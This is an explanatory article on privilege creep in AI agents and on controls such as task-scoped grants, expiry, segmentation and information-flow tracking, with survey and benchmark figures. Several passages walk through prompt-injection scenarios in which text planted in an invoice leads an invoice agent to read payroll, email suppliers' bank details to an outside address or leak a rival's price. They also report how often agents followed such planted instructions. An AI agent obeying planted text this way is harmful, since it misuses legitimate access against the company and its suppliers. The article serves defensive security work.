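Administrators tend to add permissions after errors because people complain when an agent's run fails, but excess access causes no failures for them to notice. Suppose the ticket system rejects an update because the invoice agent's role doesn't cover a new type of ticket. An administrator in a hurry may make the agent a ticket administrator, which removes the error and any reason to look again. Adding permissions this way can also undo a control that was working correctly. If an instruction planted in an invoice sends the agent to the payroll records and the payroll system denies access, an administrator who then grants that access will let the next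 such instruction succeed.

Agents gain permissions through new connectors. Connecting an agent to Jira, a ticketing product, can give it access to every project and operation that the connection covers (tianpan.co). *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, describes servers that request more scopes as developers add features and keep those scopes after developers remove the features.

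Users add to an agent's permissions when they approve a type of request permanently. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default, though 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. The study warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, as an "always allow" button does, because they may only show that the user is tired.

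A saved approval can also come to cover more than the user saw. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examines software deployments in which someone approves one main file but the run also reads others. In the history of 20 public code repositories, 542 commits changed a file that the approved run reads. In 296 of them, the main file stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would have kept the old approval valid. Tying the approval to every file the run reads closes this gap, but requires a new approval request for about one commit in ten.

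An agent that runs under a person's account inherits any change to that account's permissions. If the invoice agent uses the clerk's account and she becomes accounts manager, the agent gets her new permissions too. NCSC-NZ lists unintended role inheritance among the ways agents end up with more access than they need. Removing the extra access is hard because the company has to work out which of her permissions the agent uses. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

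Finally, some agents keep running after their purpose ends, often because the person who set them up has changed jobs. Their permissions may not have grown, but these agents no longer need any permissions. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Many companies would have trouble compiling such a registry. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026*, and fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were or what those agents could access.

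### A year of additions

All these routes fit a simple model. Let Pₜ be the number of permissions an agent holds in period t, Gₜ the number people grant during that period, and Rₜ the number they remove. Then

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + Gₜ − Rₜ.

If an agent holds Pₜ permissions at time t and its work requires Nₜ, the excess is Pₜ − Nₜ. An abandoned agent has excess permissions because Nₜ falls to zero while Pₜ stays the same.

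Suppose the invoice agent starts with 3 permissions and gains one every two weeks. If nobody removes any, it holds 3 + 26 = 29 after a year. The table compares this with three ways of removing the added permissions, assuming the agent needs each one for at most 30 days.

| What happens to the added permissions | Held at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| Nobody removes any | 29 |
| A review every 13 weeks removes half of them | 15 or 16 just before the last review, 9 or 10 after it |
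| A review every 13 weeks removes all of them | 10 just before the last review, 3 after it |
| Each one expires after 30 days | 5 or 6 |

With 30-day expiry and a new addition every 14 days, only two or three additions are active at once. The total levels off because it depends on how long each addition lasts, not on how long the agent has been running. A perfect quarterly review would leave the agent with fewer permissions right after each review, but with more than under expiry for much of the quarter.

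Expiry also removes permissions the agent still needs. If the agent needed six of the additions permanently, its owner would have to renew each one about 12 times a year. With more than 70 renewals a year, the owner may start approving them all without checking, and the agent would then have 29 permissions again.

Removing an agent's permission may not take effect immediately. NCSC-NZ describes systems that check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored result. In its example, an attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses these stored results to reach account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. A permission removed from a long-running agent in March could therefore still work until someone restarts the agent in June.

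An agent's permission count can understate its risk, because some permissions matter more than others. Nordic APIs' *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* gives a fictional example of an agent that writes quarterly audit reports. It starts with permission to read financial data, read cloud costs and write a summary. Over three months its developers add pay data, a tax-filing service and the ability to send email. Each addition seems reasonable and the total only doubles, but the email permission lets the agent send out everything the others let it read. Four other agents in the example gain permissions in a similar way. Together the five go from 13 permissions to 47, and by the third month all of them can send email.

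Microsoft's advice to analyse an agent's permissions together gets harder to follow as they accumulate, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of permissions. Three permissions make 3 pairs, and 29 make 406.

### Which controls remove what they add

A role has no end date unless somebody sets one, so the agent gains permissions whenever its work changes and loses them only at a review. Sharing a role makes this worse. If the invoice agent and two others hold the same role, an administrator who adds a permission for the invoice agent gives it to all three. Before removing it, she has to check that none of them depends on it, which gives her a reason to leave the permission in place.

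AWS recommends a permission boundary, a ceiling that an agent can't exceed even if someone changes its policies. With a ceiling of 12 permissions, the invoice agent in the model would stop gaining permissions after 18 weeks. This wouldn't reverse any creep, but before adding another permission, someone would have to decide whether to remove one or openly raise the ceiling.

AWS also recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, but short lifetimes alone don't reduce the agent's permissions. When a credential expires, the agent gets another from the same role, with the same 29 permissions. To reduce them, the company has to limit each credential to the permissions needed for the current task, as AWS advises, or set an end date on the permissions themselves.

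Agents accumulate network access when exceptions to network rules stay open. Suppose the invoice agent needs to connect to an old archive server for a two-week data transfer. The exception stays in place until someone removes it, and if the company later puts something else on that server, the agent may be able to connect to that too. NCSC-NZ warns that outdated allow lists can let agents go beyond their intended privileges. Stale exceptions are easy to find, since a firewall can record when each rule last let a connection through. An administrator can also set an expiry date when creating an exception.

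Task-scoped grants do best in the model because they expire automatically. However, the templates that define them can still accumulate permissions. If an administrator adds a permission to the invoice template after every access error, the grant issued each Monday will include all the earlier additions, even though the previous grants have expired. With one addition every two weeks, each run would begin with 29 permissions after a year. Holding them for only an hour a week is an improvement, but the agent would still have all 29 when it read a hostile invoice.

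Access can also go stale within a task. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts one unit for each unneeded permission an agent holds at each step. In a short run, the invoice agent might read an invoice, update a ticket and send an email, with a different permission needed for each step. If the system grants all three at the start, the agent holds two unneeded permissions at every step, or 6 units in total. Three units come from permissions it received too early, and three from permissions it has finished with. Granting each permission when the agent first needs it eliminates the early units but leaves the 3 units of stale access. The system must also withdraw each permission after its step to bring the total to zero.

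Yu and colleagues applied this measure to 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps. Stale access averaged 13 units whether the agent had full access, a grant for the whole task, or permissions granted on demand and then kept. It was necessarily zero when the system withdrew each permission after its step, because the simulation specified in advance what every step required. They also ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, on one simulated email task where planted text contained a request for a second email after the approved one. The model tried to send it in every run, succeeding in the nine where it still had the permission and failing in the three where the system had withdrawn it.

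One task with one small model can't show how often this would help in practice. The 12 workflows also never use the same permission twice, whereas the invoice agent would go back and forth between the database, the tickets and its email for each mismatch. Withdrawing its permissions after every step would mean granting them again a minute later. Ending them with the task seems good enough for a run of an hour, but it isn't enough for a task that stays open for weeks waiting for a supplier to reply.

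Monitoring can find unused access, but the access remains until somebody removes it. AWS offers a tool that compares an agent's permissions with its logged activity and drafts a narrower policy. AWS also suggests checking for drift every quarter. Any tool that an agent hasn't called for 90 days is a candidate for removal, according to tianpan.co. Like roles derived from past use, that rule could leave an agent without a permission it needs only at year-end. Nordic APIs recommends watching for an agent that calls a service for the first time. This can catch an agent starting to use excess access, but it can't detect unused permissions, because they produce no calls.

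Logs can also make excess permissions look necessary if the agent habitually picks tools more powerful than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues would have the system propose removing unused permissions and adding ones the agent keeps requesting, with the owner deciding each time. They note that frequent use shows the work needs a permission, but not that holding it permanently is safe. Owners could also approve a series of individually sensible additions that together grant far too much access.

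Long-running agents seem to accumulate permissions mostly because people add access to their roles and neglect to remove it. This neglect is hard to avoid because a request for access holds up work until someone answers it, while an unused permission delays no one. Any control that relies on people remembering to remove access will probably become more permissive over time, whether the access is in a role, a firewall rule or a task template. Companies can fix much of this while keeping their roles by giving every added permission an end date.

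### A survey of 205 security leaders

The most cited figures on excessive access come from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). A research firm interviewed 205 security leaders by telephone in December 2025, all at organisations with at least 500 employees. Of these leaders, 51% said their AI systems had slightly more access than a person doing the same work would get, and 19% said significantly more, which gives the widely quoted 70%. Among organisations with over-privileged AI, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the access its task required.

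Teleport (2026) claims in a press release that over-privileged AI systems "Drive 4.5x Higher Incident Rates", but the survey behind the claim can't show that excess access causes incidents. Teleport sells software that controls access to infrastructure by identity, so it benefits if companies believe that it does.

Companies that use AI more heavily may both give it more access and have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Teleport thinks financial firms had a higher incident rate than manufacturers, 84% against 44%, probably because they are further along in adopting AI. Heavier use could also explain part of the gap between 76% and 17%. Organisations that felt confident about their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest, but this doesn't show that confidence causes incidents.

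The answers may also have influenced each other, because a security chief who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to have discovered that the AI had too much access, and to say so. The total of 59% also includes 24% who suspected an AI-related incident but couldn't prove it.

Teleport doesn't give the sizes of the two groups. If 70% of the organisations were in the over-privileged group, the weighted average of the two incident rates would be 58%, close to the overall 59%, so Teleport probably formed the groups from the question about people in the same role. In that case, the low-incident group contains about 60 organisations, of which roughly 10 had an incident. "Over-privileged" would then mean having more access than a person would get, not necessarily more than the task needs. An agent that searches every server's logs for a fault may legitimately need to read more than any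 one engineer does.

I still expect excess access to make incidents worse, because an agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. The survey is weak evidence for how much worse. Respondents also reported on access only once, so the survey can't show whether these systems started with too much access or gained it over time.

### Granted and used permissions

Direct measurements of unused access mostly predate today's agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Microsoft, which sells tools for managing permissions. It found that identities across several clouds used only 1% of the permissions they held. They also cite a 2022 study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting service, had more privileges than they needed. These figures describe people and conventional programs rather than AI agents.

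Newer studies examine the software that agents use. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that applications built on the Model Context Protocol frequently run with excessive privileges. *SkillScope* (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular tasks. It found that over-privileged actions were widespread and confirmed them in 2,211 skills in the "tools" category alone. These excess privileges come with the software, so an agent can have them before it has had time to accumulate any.

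No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed the same agents for months and compared the permissions they held with the ones they used. The rate of one new permission every two weeks is therefore an assumption, and real agents may gain permissions faster or hardly at all.

A company could find out whether its agents' excess permissions come from neglect or from overly broad roles by recording each month which permissions each agent holds and when it last used them. If the excess nearly vanishes after a careful review and then builds up again, the cause is neglect. If much of it remains the day after the review because some task needs each permission, the roles are too broad for the tasks and more reviews won't help.

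## How much unneeded access roles leave, and what narrower grants cost

Even a new role that has not accumulated extra permissions can give an agent more access than its current task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* measures this excess access and the drawbacks of removing it. The paper tests the design Noyan proposed two months earlier, in which a role limits what a task classifier can grant. It appears to be the most direct comparison of roles with task-scoped access so far, but it only calculates permissions, and no agent carried out any of the tasks.

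### 600 tasks at an invented company

Noyan's test company, TechCorp, sells software and has six departments: engineering, data and analytics, security, customer success, finance, and legal and compliance. A language model wrote 600 requests that employees might send to an agent, including some with typos and some made urgent by the end of a quarter. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed, choosing from 15 such as reading a database, posting in Slack, or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and kept 100 for testing.

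Each permission counts for 3, 2 or 1 points depending on its risk. Four permissions are in the riskiest group, eight in the middle and three in the safest, so an agent that holds all of them scores

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

Three layers reduce that score. The first is a single role for each department, which lists everything its agents may ever use. The second is a classifier that predicts which permissions a task needs from the text of the request. It is a small language model that the company can run on its own machines. The third is a set of forbidden combinations, which removes one permission from certain risky pairs. The table gives averages for the 100 test tasks.

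| What the agent receives | Permissions held | Points removed | Points left | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15 | 0 | 31 | 0% |
| Department role | 11.45 | 8.65 (27.9%) | 22.35 | 2% |
| Classifier's choice, with no role | 2.41 | 26.11 (84.2%) | 4.89 | 21% |
| Role and classifier together | 2.39 | 26.15 (84.4%) | 4.85 | 23% |

The 84.4% is high partly because its baseline is an agent with every permission in the company, which no defender of roles would recommend. The 22.35 points that the roles left are a fairer baseline, and the classifier removed 17.5 of those, or 78.3%.

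Of the remaining 4.85 points, only 0.53 were excess, and the tasks needed the rest. If each task that the classifier broke lost just one permission, an estimated 17.4 to 17.8 of the roles' 22.35 points were excess. Nearly four-fifths of the access that TechCorp's roles granted was therefore unnecessary for the task at hand, and the classifier removed about 97% of that unnecessary access.

### Nearly a quarter of the tasks lost something they needed

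With the role and classifier together, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. At that rate, a company whose agents handle 1,000 such tasks a week would have to deal with 230 incomplete grants a week.

The classifier scores how confident it is that a task needs each permission, and the system grants the permissions that score above a cutoff. The recommended cutoffs are 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the safest. If the database and the company wiki both score 0.7, the agent gets the wiki but not the database, which is in the riskiest group. With lower cutoffs, fewer tasks fail for lack of a permission, but agents get more permissions they don't need.

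Noyan says he set a standard before running the experiments. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and precision should be at least 0.90. Precision here means the share of grants that were correct, averaged over the 15 permissions. No configuration met both conditions:

- The small classifier reached a precision of 0.941 at its strictest setting, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission. At its loosest, 16% did, and precision fell to 0.832.
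- Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that Noyan tried in the same job, got the missing-permission rate down to 10%, with a precision of 0.697. Its precision never reached 0.90 at any setting.
- A fixed list of approved addresses for outside email, combined with the small classifier, gave the best balance. Precision was 0.940, and 18% of tasks still lacked something.

The list of addresses helped because it replaced a guess with a rule. No similar fix exists for the rest of the missing permissions, which were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15. The excess grants were more concentrated, with permission to read the database accounting for a quarter of them and about a third of their risk.

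Noyan blames that on the permission, which covers both harmless and sensitive data. The invoice agent has the same problem if "read the database" covers both invoices and suppliers' bank details. Even a perfect classifier would have to grant both or neither. Splitting the permission in two would probably help more than a better classifier, and it would also improve an ordinary role.

### Why the forbidden combinations added nothing, then blocked legitimate work

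The final layer had three rules. An agent that can read the database may not make web requests, unless it works for data and analytics. An agent that can read the database may not send email outside the company, except in four departments whose work requires it. No agent may both read uploaded files and make web requests.

When applied after the classifier, these rules removed no permissions, because none of the classifier's 100 grants contained a forbidden pair. The classifier granted between two and three permissions per task on average. When Noyan removed the departmental exceptions from the two database rules, the rules took effect on seven tasks. In six of those, they removed a permission that the classifier had correctly granted.

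To see what the rules would do if an attacker bypassed the classifier, Noyan applied them directly to the department roles. The rules lowered three departments' scores by 3 points each, or 11.5% to 13.6%. They also blocked 9 of 150 engineering tasks (6%), 20 of 90 security tasks (22%) and 28 of 90 data and analytics tasks (31%).

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would not have broken a rule, because they did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Every department's role includes reading uploaded files, so an analyst's agent holds that permission even when the task involves no file. Because the role combines that permission with web access, the rule removes web access, and a task that needed only the web fails.

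A company could avoid most of this by enforcing the rules during the run, so that the agent keeps both permissions until it uses one and then loses the other. Noyan proposes this but did not test it. It resembles Silverlock's design, in which routes close once the agent has read protected data. It seems a much better use of such rules than trimming a role in advance.

### How far to trust the comparison

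TechCorp's roles are a weak form of role-based access control because they cover whole departments, while Microsoft recommends roles for discrete tasks. The finance role scores 19 points, while the invoice agent's three permissions could score at most 9 on the same scale, even if all three were in the riskiest group. A company that already uses narrow roles would gain much less than 78.3% from a classifier. The gap between Noyan's two percentages comes from department-wide roles, though he attributes it to role-based access in general.

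Noyan first found 46 cases in which a generated task needed a permission outside its department's role. He resolved all but three, mostly by widening the roles, for example by giving three more departments access to email. Real administrators might do the same, but wider roles leave more permissions for the classifier to remove.

The score treats every removed permission as a gain, even one the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score perfectly. For example, adding the roles to the classifier raised the share removed from 84.2% to 84.4%, but the whole increase came from two tasks that lost a permission they required. The roles did only harm on these tasks, but they are meant to limit the damage when someone misleads the classifier, and the experiment could not show that benefit because all 600 requests were legitimate.

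One person designed the system, wrote the rules and ran the tests. The model's labels are also uncertain. A single reviewer checked 60 of them and later settled his own disagreements with the model, and even then the labels were exactly right for only 85% of the sampled tasks. So some of the 23% of tasks that seemed to lack a permission may not have needed it, and others that seemed fine may have lacked one.

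A live agent might finish a task by another route when a permission is missing. It might also discover halfway through that it needs access nobody could have predicted from the request, as when a support ticket leads it to the source code. Noyan's classifier uses only the opening request, so these unexpected needs could make the true failure rate higher than 23%.

A company can measure its own refusal rate before blocking anything. In what Noyan calls observe-only mode, the agent keeps its full role, and the system logs each call that the narrower grant would have refused. After a month, the company would know which tasks a stricter system would have interrupted. Recurring work such as the Monday invoice run can use a written template instead of a classifier.

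### What happens when live agents come under attack

Noyan's score measures what an agent could do with its permissions, while most tests of live agents measure what the agent did. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation needs both measures, since an agent may behave well in every test run while holding access that could do serious harm.

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, Slack, travel and office work and encounter text planted to redirect them. Shi and colleagues used it to test Progent, which checks each tool call against rules written for the task. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 39.9% of attacked runs without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

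Every expansion of the agent's permissions was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. In AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so a careful user would have had little to review. When a person reviewed them, no attack succeeded, though the test assumed the reviewer would always reject a malicious address.

Shi and colleagues say that the agent could still finish its tasks with Progent, but they show this only in charts. Later papers report numbers from rerunning Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026), *Kairos* (2026) and *Bounded Agents* (2026) each propose a competing system, whose developers have some interest in how Progent performs. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that generates new attacks.

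| Test of Progent on AgentDojo tasks | Attack success | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1.0% | Shown only in a chart |
| *AutoDojo*, standard attacks | 1.5% | 31.9% |
| *AutoDojo*, generated attacks | 3.6% | 38.0% |
| *SecureClaw* | 3.8% | 53.6% |
| *Kairos*, three different agents | 5.4% to 11.5% | 32.0% to 70.2% |
| *Bounded Agents*, rules written by hand | 0% | 59.7% (banking), 88.5% (office work) |

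Progent did worse in most of the reruns than in the original test, though still far better than an undefended GPT-4o agent. The papers differed in which models they used to run the agent and write the rules. Shi and colleagues also left out two travel attacks that they thought even a person couldn't detect, which may explain part of the gap. The zero in *Bounded Agents* came from handwritten rules. Shi and colleagues also found that handwritten rules could stop every attack on ASB, but such rules take people time to write.

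The effect of narrower grants on task completion is harder to establish. With no attack under way, agents using Progent finished 60.8% of tasks in *SecureClaw* and 57.9% in *AutoDojo*. *ATrust* (2026) found that an undefended GPT-4o agent finished 70.9%. This suggests that Progent reduces task completion somewhat, but the difference could come from the models.

AgentDojo's tool filter is a cruder control with clearer before-and-after figures. It uses a model to pick the tools a task needs and removes the others before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the filter's results from published runs of one GPT-4o agent on 76 tasks. When it wasn't under attack, the agent finished 67.1% of tasks without the filter and 69.7% with it. Under attack, it finished 51.0% without the filter and 56.1% with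 it. Attacks succeeded in 6.5% of runs with the filter.

The gap between 67.1% and 69.7% is only two tasks, so the filter probably made no difference to ordinary work. Shi and colleagues had reported that the same filter reduced completion, because it removes a whole tool when only some uses of it are dangerous. The loss still looks smaller than Noyan's 23%. AgentDojo's requests often state their goal clearly, which makes the right tools easier to predict. Noyan also counted a task as broken if any labelled permission was missing, even if the agent could have done without it.

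Stricter designs can make agents fail many more ordinary tasks. CaMeL derives the agent's program from the user's request, so that untrusted text can't alter it. *SecureClaw* found that no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for Progent. A company would accept that only if the permissions at stake were very dangerous.

How many attacks these controls prevent depends on the model. Undefended agents in *ATrust* followed planted instructions in 46.7% of attacked runs with GPT-4o and 8.3% with Kimi-K2.5. Shi and colleagues measured 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent and 0.5% with it. Per 1,000 attacks, Progent would prevent 389 against their GPT-4o agent and 63 against their Claude Sonnet 4 agent. The most quoted results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they probably overstate what a company with a newer model would gain.

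A low attack rate also doesn't mean that little excess access remains. In the AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, even when the task didn't need them. The unneeded permissions count as excess in Noyan's sense but hardly affect the attack score.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) isolates the effect of narrower grants better, by running the same agent with broad and with task-scoped permissions. The attack success rate was lower with the narrow grants, by 58.3 percentage points in one version of the test and 33.3 in the other. But there were only six tasks, each run twice, so the differences were seven and four runs out of 12. The agent used a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which made no useful progress on two of the tasks. The researchers also wrote the narrow permissions themselves, so the results are encouraging evidence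 that scoping helps when the scope is right, but they don't show how often an automatic system would choose the right scope.

### How often the user has to answer

MiniScope finds the narrowest set of existing OAuth permissions for a plan. Zhu and colleagues compared its permissions with those that language models chose for the same plans, using invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. They didn't measure attacks or completed tasks.

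For plans that involved several applications, the permissions GPT-5 chose allowed 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, compared with 1.47 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.19 times for Qwen3-30B. MiniScope's permissions allowed about 30 operations on average, so a ratio of 1.47 would mean roughly 14 unnecessary ones. No model could do better than MiniScope in this comparison, because MiniScope's own answer defined the minimum. Still, the figures suggest that asking a model to follow least privilege isn't enough, especially when the application's permissions are complicated.

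Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting email, although the product was advertised as only reading it.

Calculating the narrower permissions added 1% to 6% to the time a task took. The greater burden is on users, who have to confirm some requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, 18% to 60% needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Simulated users who always chose "always allow" soon stopped seeing prompts.

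That range isn't comparable with Progent's 6%, which is a share of rule changes, or with Noyan's 23%, which is a share of tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends that researchers report false denials, delays and the burden on users alongside attacks prevented. Claims such as the one in *Beyond OAuth* show why this is needed. On the researchers' own benchmark, its system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. No independent test appears to have confirmed this result, which would remove the trade-off between blocking attacks and allowing legitimate work if it held elsewhere.

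### Roles and segmentation on the same tasks

No published study appears to have tested roles and identity-based segmentation on the same agent tasks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar test, which would compare its own design with four others. One of the four combines ordinary roles with software that inspects outgoing data, but none is segmentation alone.

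Network controls have received little study in this field. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, puts only one paper in its category for controlling outbound traffic. That paper's system filters the content of messages between agents and limits how much detail they disclose. The system reduced attacks in hundreds of simulations, but the paper didn't test which machines an agent should be able to contact.

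A direct comparison of segmentation and narrow roles looks feasible because Shi and colleagues have already moved AgentDojo's tools onto MCP servers. A researcher could give each service its own server and run the same tasks four times: with an open network and broad permissions, with segmentation only, with narrow roles only, and with both. For each run, the researcher should record whether attacks succeeded, which tasks the agent completed, and which unneeded operations it could still have performed.

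AgentDojo's current attacks would probably make segmentation look weak, because a banking agent has to reach the bank's server to pay a bill, and the attacker's transfer goes to the same server. Segmentation should matter more when an attacker wants something on a machine that the task never uses, such as payroll in the invoice example. A fair test would need both kinds of attack. It would also need services that can call one another, since a segmented agent may still reach payroll through the ticket system.

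## Whether the controls hold when an agent misuses access it is allowed

Much of the harm companies fear from agents resembles the banking agent's transfer to an attacker, which segmentation can't block. The agent legitimately holds the credential, permission and connection it uses, but it uses them for somebody else's purpose. Security engineers have known about this problem since the 1970s, when a computing company lost its billing records because of it.

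### A compiler with two sources of authority

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

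Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler can't refuse to write in other people's directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write in its own directory either, because somebody with legitimate access might want output there. Staff would have to update a list of sensitive files whenever they added such a file. The compiler's code was correct when written and became dangerous only when somebody granted the licence.

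Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. Tymshare let programs choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to change the billing file could not provide one for it.

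Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too. They would help, but they wouldn't stop every confused deputy attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* for their model of a small programming language, where ordinary access control offers no defence against these attacks. Capabilities work when the attacker has to name the target, as Tymshare's customer did, but can fail when the attacker only influences what the deputy does with capabilities it already has. The paper describes restrictions on programs that would stop the remaining attacks, but these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

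A supplier who plants an instruction in an invoice usually doesn't need to give the invoice agent a token, because the agent can already read the database and send mail. The planted text only affects how the agent uses those permissions.

### One hostile invoice and four controls

Suppose a note in an invoice says that the company's auditors need every supplier's bank details, and gives an email address. The invoice agent looks up the bank details of all 312 suppliers and sends them to that address, passing every identity, role and network check. Even a single permission can be misused. In *SoK*, Shi and colleagues describe an agent with permission to read email, which it could use to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links.

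None of the four controls can stop the agent from reading the remark, since reading invoices is its job. They differ in whether they can stop the query or the email.

A role that excludes the table of bank details can stop the query, and one that limits recipients to known suppliers can stop the email. A role with permissions as broad as "read the database" and "send mail" stops neither.

Network rules can't stop either step while one agent needs both servers. Abrams recommends isolating systems that send data out from systems that store it. The company would have to split the invoice agent's job between two agents, one that can read the database but not contact the mail server, and one that can send mail but not contact the database. If the first could pass on only an invoice number and the size of the mismatch, the bank details couldn't get out. This seems a good design, but much of the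 protection comes from restricting what one agent can tell the other, which rules about connections don't do.

A task-scoped grant can stop both steps if the system sets its scope before the agent reads any invoices. The grant could cover only order numbers and amounts, and allow email only to the 19 suppliers who sent invoices that week. Monitoring can't prevent the query, but it can hold the email once it detects an unusual read.

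A subtler remark in an invoice could defeat all four. Suppose a dishonest supplier bills for too many items, so that the agent has to write to it, and uses the invoice to ask for a comparison with other suppliers' prices in the reply. The agent needs to read every supplier's prices to check that week's invoices, and it needs to email this supplier. One extra sentence in that email would disclose a rival's price, even though the query was ordinary, the address was permitted and the agent was working on the right task. A monitor would have to read the email and recognise that the price belonged to another supplier.

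### Limits lost between the policy and the credential

Sometimes the software doesn't enforce the limit that a person approved. Zhou and Zhang's summary for Alice could also have gone to Bob, because the credential said only that the agent could send mail. They turn the lesson into a condition. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, and ℰ(M(P)) everything those controls allow to happen. Then the condition is

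α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits, and α translates what the software does into the policy's terms. In other words, everything the controls allow must lie within what the person approved.

In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains one effect, sending the summary to Alice. The credential allows any message to any address. The mapping α translates a delivery to Bob's address into "send the summary to Bob", which is not in ⟦P⟧. The condition therefore fails, even though the mail service validated the credential correctly. Controls that blocked some permitted messages to Alice would still satisfy the condition, but the agent would get less done.

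Software can check this condition automatically only in favourable circumstances:

- The policy and the effects of each tool must be in a simple enough logic, such as rules over finite lists.
- If α can't tell exactly which resources a call will affect, it must include all the possibilities.
- The agent must have no way around the checks. A perfect list of recipients on one mail server achieves little if the agent can connect to another, so closed network paths still matter here.

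Someone also has to describe each tool accurately. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which state what data a tool operation may read, where it may send that data, and what it may change. A contract that lists effects the operation cannot have will block permitted work, and one that omits real effects will let unauthorised actions through.

Contracts also go out of date. Suppose the ticket system starts emailing every update to everyone who follows a ticket, including suppliers. The invoice agent's permission to update tickets would then give it a second way to send mail outside the company. The tool's name and arguments would stay the same, so nobody looking at the agent's permissions would see a difference.

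### Two valid purchases when the task allows one

Limits on quantity can fail when agents share a task. Zhou and Zhang's two purchasing agents each stay within a limit of one item, but together they can buy two. Ordinary roles and network rules don't keep a running total, and a token that permits one purchase limits only the agent that holds it.

A shared record of purchases and reservations can enforce the total with a simple rule. If the task allows n items, the agents have bought u, and they have reserved r, the system should allow a request for q more only if

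u + r + q ≤ n.

If the check passes, the system must add q to r in the same indivisible step. With n = 1, the first agent's reservation raises r to 1, so the second agent's request fails because 0 + 1 + 1 is more than 1. If the system checked first and reserved later, both agents could pass the check before either had reserved anything.

Timeouts make this harder, because the first purchase may still have gone through even if the shop doesn't reply. Releasing the reservation could let another agent buy a second item, but holding it indefinitely could leave the user with nothing. Conventional programs attach the same identifier to every attempt at an order so that the shop can recognise a repeat. An agent might change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the order or using a different tool, and the new attempt would no longer carry the old identifier.

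Zhou and Zhang would keep the reservation until the shop confirms what happened to the original order. That seems right for purchases, where a delay usually does less harm than a duplicate order, but it works only if the shop provides a way to check.

### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

To protect the rival's price, the company needs a control that still applies after the agent has legitimately read it. Information-flow control attaches labels to data that record who may receive it and how far to trust its source. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. If R(x) is the set of parties who may see x, and the agent produces z from x and y, then

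R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Suppose only the company and supplier A may see A's price, and only the company and supplier B may see B's. An email based on both prices may go only to the company, so the system refuses to send it to A. It would allow an email based on A's invoice alone.

CaMeL and Fides apply this idea to agents. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, CaMeL separates planning from data processing. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks which values depend on which, and checks the policy at each tool call. For the invoice agent, the plan might be to compare each invoice with its order and email that invoice's supplier about any mismatch. The system would set this plan from the clerk's request, so a remark in an invoice couldn't add a step, though it could still cause a wrong value within a step, such as a misread amount.

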